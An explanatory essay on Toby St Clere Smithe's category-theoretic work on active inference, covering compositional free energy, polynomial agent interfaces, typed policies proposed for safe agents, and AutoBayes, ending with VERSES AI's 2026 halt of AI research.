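Summing over *y* afterwards gives the ordinary joined channel, so the only change is that one discards the information later. In the example, the colleague has to predict both how the commuter travels and whether she is on time, so his errors can no longer cancel.

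The same rule then works for inference. For the earlier chain, in which *c* leads from *x* to *y* and *d* from *y* to *z*, the loss of the whole is

$$L_\pi(z)=L^d_{c\bullet\pi}(z)+\sum_y d'_{c\bullet\pi}(y\mid z)\,L^c_\pi(y),$$

where *d*′ is the approximate inversion of *d*. One first scores the inference from the observation to the intermediate state. One then scores the inference from each intermediate state to the cause, and averages these scores using the probabilities that the first inference produced.

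This sum is exact for relative entropy but not for free energy, which matters because free energy is the loss that a system can actually compute. Each link's free energy includes the surprise of whatever that link takes as its observation. The sum therefore counts the surprise of the intermediate state as well as that of the final observation, so it is too large by the average surprise of the intermediate state. Smithe's framework permits such discrepancies as long as one keeps track of them.

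In *Compositional Active Inference I* (St. Clere Smithe, 2021), a game's score depended on its whole context, including whatever would later happen to its output. The 2023 version, which appears in the final thesis, needs only the prior and the observation. This version uses copy-composition, which leaves an extra copy behind when a channel is joined to one that does nothing. Such a join should change nothing, so Smithe had to add a second layer of arrows that can discard the copy. *Copy-composition for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2024) addresses this problem.

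Smithe also noticed that his rule for adding losses closely resembles the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning researchers use to compute the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. He suggested that algorithms for inference and reinforcement learning might be more than superficially similar, but did not develop the idea.

### Active inference in pictures

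The paper with Tull and Kleiner followed in August 2023. Tull was by then at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and Kleiner was at the universities of Munich and Bamberg. The paper uses *string diagrams*, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the variables that pass between them. A wire can split, which copies the variable, or end, which discards it. In a diagram of the kitchen alarm from earlier, the wire for "fire" splits in two. One branch enters the alarm's box and the other continues to the edge of the diagram, so the whole diagram gives the joint probabilities of fire and ringing.

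Researchers in active inference already drew diagrams of their models, but they worked out the updating and the free energy in ordinary algebra. Tull and colleagues do all of it in diagrams, following precise rules about which changes to a diagram are valid. In their account, an agent has a model of how its actions and the hidden states of the world lead to what it observes. Its preferences are expressed as a prior over what it will observe, instead of the reward used in reinforcement learning. The agent infers both the hidden states and its plan of action.

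Their main result is a derivation, entirely in diagrams, of the formula by which an agent does this approximately by minimising free energy. They write that the formula is usually justified more heuristically. They also define free energy for *open* models, which have inputs still to be connected, and prove that a system can minimise its overall free energy by minimising it within each component. Active inference needs something like this if it is to apply both to a single neuron and to the brain that contains it. The mathematics is much simpler than that of statistical games and closer to what active inference researchers already write down, so this is probably the better of the two approaches to learn first.

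### How others have used the work

Smithe was one of several people developing what they called categorical cybernetics. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), by Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, describes processes that interact with an environment on one side and a controller on the other, such as a neural network and the algorithm that trains it. Smithe adapted one of its constructions for copy-composition. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) cites his paper with Braithwaite and Hedges. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) uses coalgebras, as his 2022 paper did, but only for systems that move in discrete steps. This similarity does not establish that it drew on his work.

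One could object that much of this restates known results in harder language. The chain rule for relative entropy is standard, and the circuits he derives in *Compositional Active Inference II* come from the existing neuroscience literature. He answers in that paper that the derivation explains the circuits' structure and saves modellers from starting afresh with each model. In the thesis he goes further, comparing category theory to the internet and predicting that it will become "conceptual infrastructure" for science.

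The method could plausibly save labour, and the work clarifies which losses add up exactly. But deriving circuits that others had already proposed mainly checks that the method works. The case would be stronger if someone found a circuit with these tools before neuroscientists observed it, or if a group of modellers adopted them because they saved time.

Topos held a workshop, ACT2Infer, in Berkeley on 18–20 September 2024 to try to bring the applied category theory and active inference communities together. Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* (2024) lists Smithe among the ten participants, who came from one or both fields. Spivak and Sophie Libkind organised the workshop, with funding from the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear. The discussions ranged from toy models of active inference to governance and identity, and each participant gave a five-minute talk at the end. Libkind's main conceptual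 takeaway, described in *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (2024), was an account of active inference in terms of polynomial functors, the same mathematics that Smithe had proposed for it in 2021.

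## What did he work on at VERSES, and what is known of his position since?

By June 2023, more than a year before the ACT2Infer workshop, Smithe was listing VERSES AI as an affiliation on his papers. VERSES is a publicly traded company that issues its announcements from Vancouver. Karl Friston was the company's chief scientist, and its main product was Genius, a platform for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. Its research page presented active inference as a way to build AI systems that learn from less data and track their own uncertainty.

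In June 2024 Smithe listed both VERSES and Topos on one paper and only VERSES on another. In February 2025 the mathematician John Baez surveyed the organisations that had hired category theorists to work on AI, in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez 2025), and Smithe replied in the comments. He wrote that his work had started during his doctorate, continued on the FQXi grant through Topos, and "is now funded by VERSES". Baez had asked whether he was working in academia. Smithe suggested that the test was access to eduroam, the wifi network that universities share. He had no access then, so he placed himself on "the industrial side of things", though he still spent a lot of time at the University of Strathclyde with Jules Hedges and Neil Ghani.

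Smithe also co-wrote two papers in these years that were not mainly about his mathematics. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) has many authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2023), which the journal *Entropy* published in April 2024, is about how people act on shared goals. *Protention* is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the anticipation that is part of any experience, such as expecting the next note of a tune. Two people carrying a table through a doorway need to anticipate the same next step. The paper combines Husserl's account with active inference and category theory. Smithe probably contributed to the category theory, since it is the part closest to his other work.

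### Agents and their interfaces

Researchers in active inference usually give an agent one fixed list of actions and one fixed list of observations. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) considers agents whose possible actions and observations change, such as a person who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. He proposes giving the agent's generative model a polynomial interface, so that the available actions can depend on the situation.

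Computer programs often have interfaces like this. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that one program accepts from others. Smithe's own example is a calculator, where addition and multiplication each take two numbers and negation takes one. For a case in which the available commands change, suppose an agent edits a file on a shared server. While the file is closed, the agent can ask to open it or wait. Once the file is open, the agent can read it, write to it or close it. The interface is

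$$p=y^2+y^3.$$

This interface belongs to the agent's model of the server, so its two configurations are what the server can show the agent ("closed" or "open"), and its inputs are the agent's commands. If the list of commands were fixed, all five would always be available, and the interface would be 2*y*⁵.

The generative model adds hidden states and rules for how they change. Say there are three states: the file is free, another user has locked it, or the agent has it open. The first two look the same to the agent, because the server shows "closed" in both. Asking to open a free file works 90% of the time, and asking to open a locked one never works.

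The other half of the agent is a *controller*, which chooses the commands. It receives whatever the model puts out and supplies whatever the model needs, so its interface is a mirror image of the model's. Smithe writes this interface as [*p*, *y*], and for the shared file it is

$$[p,y]=(2\times3)\,y^2=6y^2.$$

The exponent is the number of things the server can show, which is two. The 6 is the number of possible rules for responding, since a rule has to name one of two commands for a closed file and one of three for an open file. If a rule could name any of the five commands in either case, there would be 25 rules, and 19 of them would include a command the server would reject.

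The controller's internal state is a belief, which gives a probability to each state of the model. Suppose the agent starts out 20% sure that someone else has locked the file. It asks to open the file, and the server still shows "closed". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lock is now

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.71,$$

so a sensible controller might wait before asking again.

Once joined, the model and the controller need no further input, and the agent can run them forward to predict the results of its commands. The real server is outside this loop and may behave differently. Smithe intends the controller to choose actions that minimise *expected free energy*, which means trying to bring the world the agent infers closer to the world it expects.

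He checks that, with a fixed interface, his definition gives the components of an ordinary active inference agent. But the definition is looser than his description of it. It specifies what the controller receives and returns, but doesn't require the controller to follow Bayes' rule or lower free energy. A controller that ignored all evidence, waiting whenever the file was closed and closing it whenever it was open, would still count as an agent.

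### Agents that manage other agents

Smithe also defines agents that contain others. Suppose one agent edits the shared file, another sends messages to colleagues, and a manager is responsible for finishing a report and telling everyone about it. The manager has its own model and controller. Its model uses the two agents' predictions about the file and the messages to predict something on a larger scale, such as whether the report is done. The model also turns a high-level action ("finish the report") into an input for each agent's model. The manager's controller uses its beliefs and the high-level observation to generate observations for the two agents, which update their own beliefs and choose actions. Those actions go back to the manager's controller.

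From outside, the three look like a single agent with one interface, so another manager could treat them as one of its subordinates. The rules for joining agents determine all the connections, and Smithe writes that one could in principle automate the process. He also says that Friston's hierarchical models, in which each level sets the context for the one below, are a special case. He sketches the correspondence and leaves the details to the reader.

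His answer to the bicycle question is more speculative. Changes of interface are themselves arrows in a category, and a category can be turned into a polynomial interface. Its configurations are the category's objects, and the actions available in each configuration are the arrows out of that object. An agent with such an interface would act by changing its own structure or another agent's. If the server's owners added a "delete" command, the agent could extend its interface to include that command. Smithe writes that "one might imagine" such an agent finding the structure that best explains its observations, but he gives no learning rule and no argument that the search would succeed.

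### What he has said about safe agents

In his May 2021 talk, Smithe asked whether logic could constrain an agent's behaviour, and *Structured Active Inference* returns to that question. In ordinary active inference, a *policy* is a sequence of actions, and any sequence is allowed. Here each action has to be available when its turn comes. Smithe calls such policies *typed*, by analogy with programming languages in which a type checker rejects a program that, for example, multiplies a number by a name. A checker could reject the policy "read, then open" for a closed file before the agent sent anything to the server. The policy "open, then read" is harder to check because the first command may fail, so a safe plan would have to branch on the server's response.

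Type checking can establish only that a command is valid, and overwriting a colleague's work is a valid command once the file is open. To rule out such actions, Smithe proposes stating goals and constraints as formulas in a logic, possibly one that can express time and degrees of truth. A formula might require, for instance, that the agent never write to a file it hasn't read. An agent would pursue a goal only after someone had certified, within bounds, that doing so was safe, and managers could pass formal specifications down to the agents below them. He cites Safeguarded AI, a programme with similar aims at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to Baez, the programme had £59 million and planned to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to build an AI "gatekeeper" that reduces the risks from other AI agents.

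Smithe calls typed policies "an important step towards safe artificial agents" and expects the logic to be crucial for building AI systems whose safety people can verify. The paper supports much less than these claims. Smithe works out only one logical structure, which attaches a prior to a generative model. For the rest, he refers readers to a textbook on categorical logic and leaves them to adapt it to agents. He gives no specification language or checking procedure, and he doesn't prove that any agent is safe.

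Even in a complete version, a proof about an agent's policy would apply only to the agent's generative model. If the model omits something the real server does, such as emailing every user whenever a file closes, a policy can satisfy the specification and still cause trouble. Any attempt to guarantee safety by proof has this problem, but Smithe's distinction between the model and the real process at least makes it easy to see where the gap is.

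He described the paper as an announcement of work in progress and said that a full paper would follow soon. He built no software and ran no simulations for it. He gave a talk on the subject in 2024 for the MathStream series, according to the event page *Structured Active Inference*. The full paper doesn't appear in *Toby St Clere Smithe*, a bibliography on the database CSAuthors that runs to March 2025.

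### Graphical models

That June, Smithe returned to copy-composition, which joins channels without discarding the intermediate variable. He called his 2023 construction of it "largely ad hoc".

*Copy-composition for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, his paper for ACT 2024, avoids the extra copy left by an arrow that does nothing. It describes each arrow through its complete records. In the earlier example, suppose the weather affects how the commuter travels, and her transport affects whether she is on time. The first arrow's records are pairs of weather and transport, and the second's are pairs of transport and punctuality. Joining the arrows means matching records that agree about transport, which gives triples of weather, transport and punctuality. The arrow that does nothing to transport has records containing only the transport, so matching them with the first arrow's pairs returns the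 same pairs.

Smithe proves that this works for *Bayesian networks*, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on certain earlier variables. He then proves a similar result for *factor graphs*, which have no direction. A factor graph multiplies together several functions that share variables. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are each choosing between two cafés. Bob likes to eat with Ann, so one factor is 3 if they choose the same café and 1 if they don't. A second factor follows the same rule for Bob and Carol. Joining the factors means copying Bob's choice into both and multiplying the results. Each of the two outcomes where all three choose the same café has a weight of 9, for a total of 18. The weights of all eight possible outcomes add up to 32, so the probability that they all eat together is 18/32, or about 56%.

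This brought his mathematics closer to the company's methods, since VERSES described active inference as passing messages between the parts of similar graphs. But his theorems are about how to build the models. He left inference on factor graphs for later, and the paper contains no experiments.

### AutoBayes

His next paper, *AutoBayes* (2025), was aimed at people who work in statistical machine learning. He wrote it with Marco Perin, another category theorist at VERSES. The paper begins with automatic differentiation, a software technique that applies the chain rule to every step of a program, so that people who design new neural networks don't have to work out the derivatives by hand. Researchers who do approximate Bayesian inference still often derive the loss function for each complex model themselves, and Smithe and Perin wanted to automate this work too.

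The obstacle was that, in Smithe's 2023 account, the free energies of two links added up to too much. The excess comes from the priors. Each link's free energy included a term for its prior, but the second link's prior is just the first one pushed forward. Smithe and Perin therefore leave the prior out, and give each link an *open* free energy:

$$F^c_\pi(y)=\sum_x c'_\pi(x\mid y)\big[-\log c(y\mid x)\big]-H\big(c'_\pi(y)\big).$$

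As before, *c*′ is the approximate inversion of *c*. The first term is the *energy*, which is high when the inferred causes make the observation unlikely. *H* is the *entropy*, which measures how spread out the inferred belief is. Energies add along a chain, while entropies must be averaged over the intermediate state. Smithe and Perin treat the two separately, which makes the 2023 rule for adding losses exact for free energy too. The prior enters once, as a separate piece at the start of the chain.

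In the earlier example of the blood marker and the positive test, with exact inversions, the test contributes 0.082 to the free energy, the marker 0.463 and the prior 0.633. The total is 1.178, which is the surprise of a positive result, −log 0.308. Adding the older free energies for the two links instead gives 2.273. The excess of about 1.1 is the average surprise of the marker.

Smithe and Perin conclude that one can optimise a complex model by optimising its parts, provided that the right priors and inferences pass between them. For example, if a laboratory revises its estimate of how often ill patients have a high marker, the prior for the marker changes, and so does the loss from interpreting the test, even though the test itself is unchanged. A program that improved each part using only that part's own derivatives would miss this effect. Smithe and Perin acknowledge this and say that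 an implementation could account for it. There is also a loss when two inferences run side by side, because each receives only its own part of the prior, without any correlation between the two parts.

They show how several standard methods fit the framework, including expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring hidden variables and adjusting the model, and Bayesian deep learning, which infers probabilities for a neural network's weights. They also allow the kind of data to vary with the situation, so a weather model could include tides at sea but not inland.

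Smithe and Perin write that the Bayesian chain rule "heralds a new era for Bayesian methods". That seems premature, because automatic differentiation became popular for its speed on real networks, and they had no program to test. They named implementation as their next task, but they note that pushing priors forward takes about as much computation as exact inversion, so any implementation would need further approximations.

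### The end of AI research at VERSES

On 16 January 2026, VERSES announced that it was restructuring its workforce to concentrate on its core markets. It laid off about half its staff, according to BriefGlance's *VERSES AI Slashes Staff by Half in High-Stakes Survival Pivot* (2026), which also reports a net loss of $19.5 million on revenue of $400,000 for the six months to September 2025. On 10 February, VERSES announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons and that David Scott had become interim chief executive.

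On 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it would stop AI research and development. The board cited the company's limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said the company had tried for four months to raise money, merge or sell assets, but had not reached a deal. Friston resigned as chief science officer, and the company gave no reason. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters.

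VERSES did not mention Smithe in the June announcement. His last documented affiliation is with VERSES Research, on the March 2025 paper *AutoBayes*. The public record shows no departure date and no later job.
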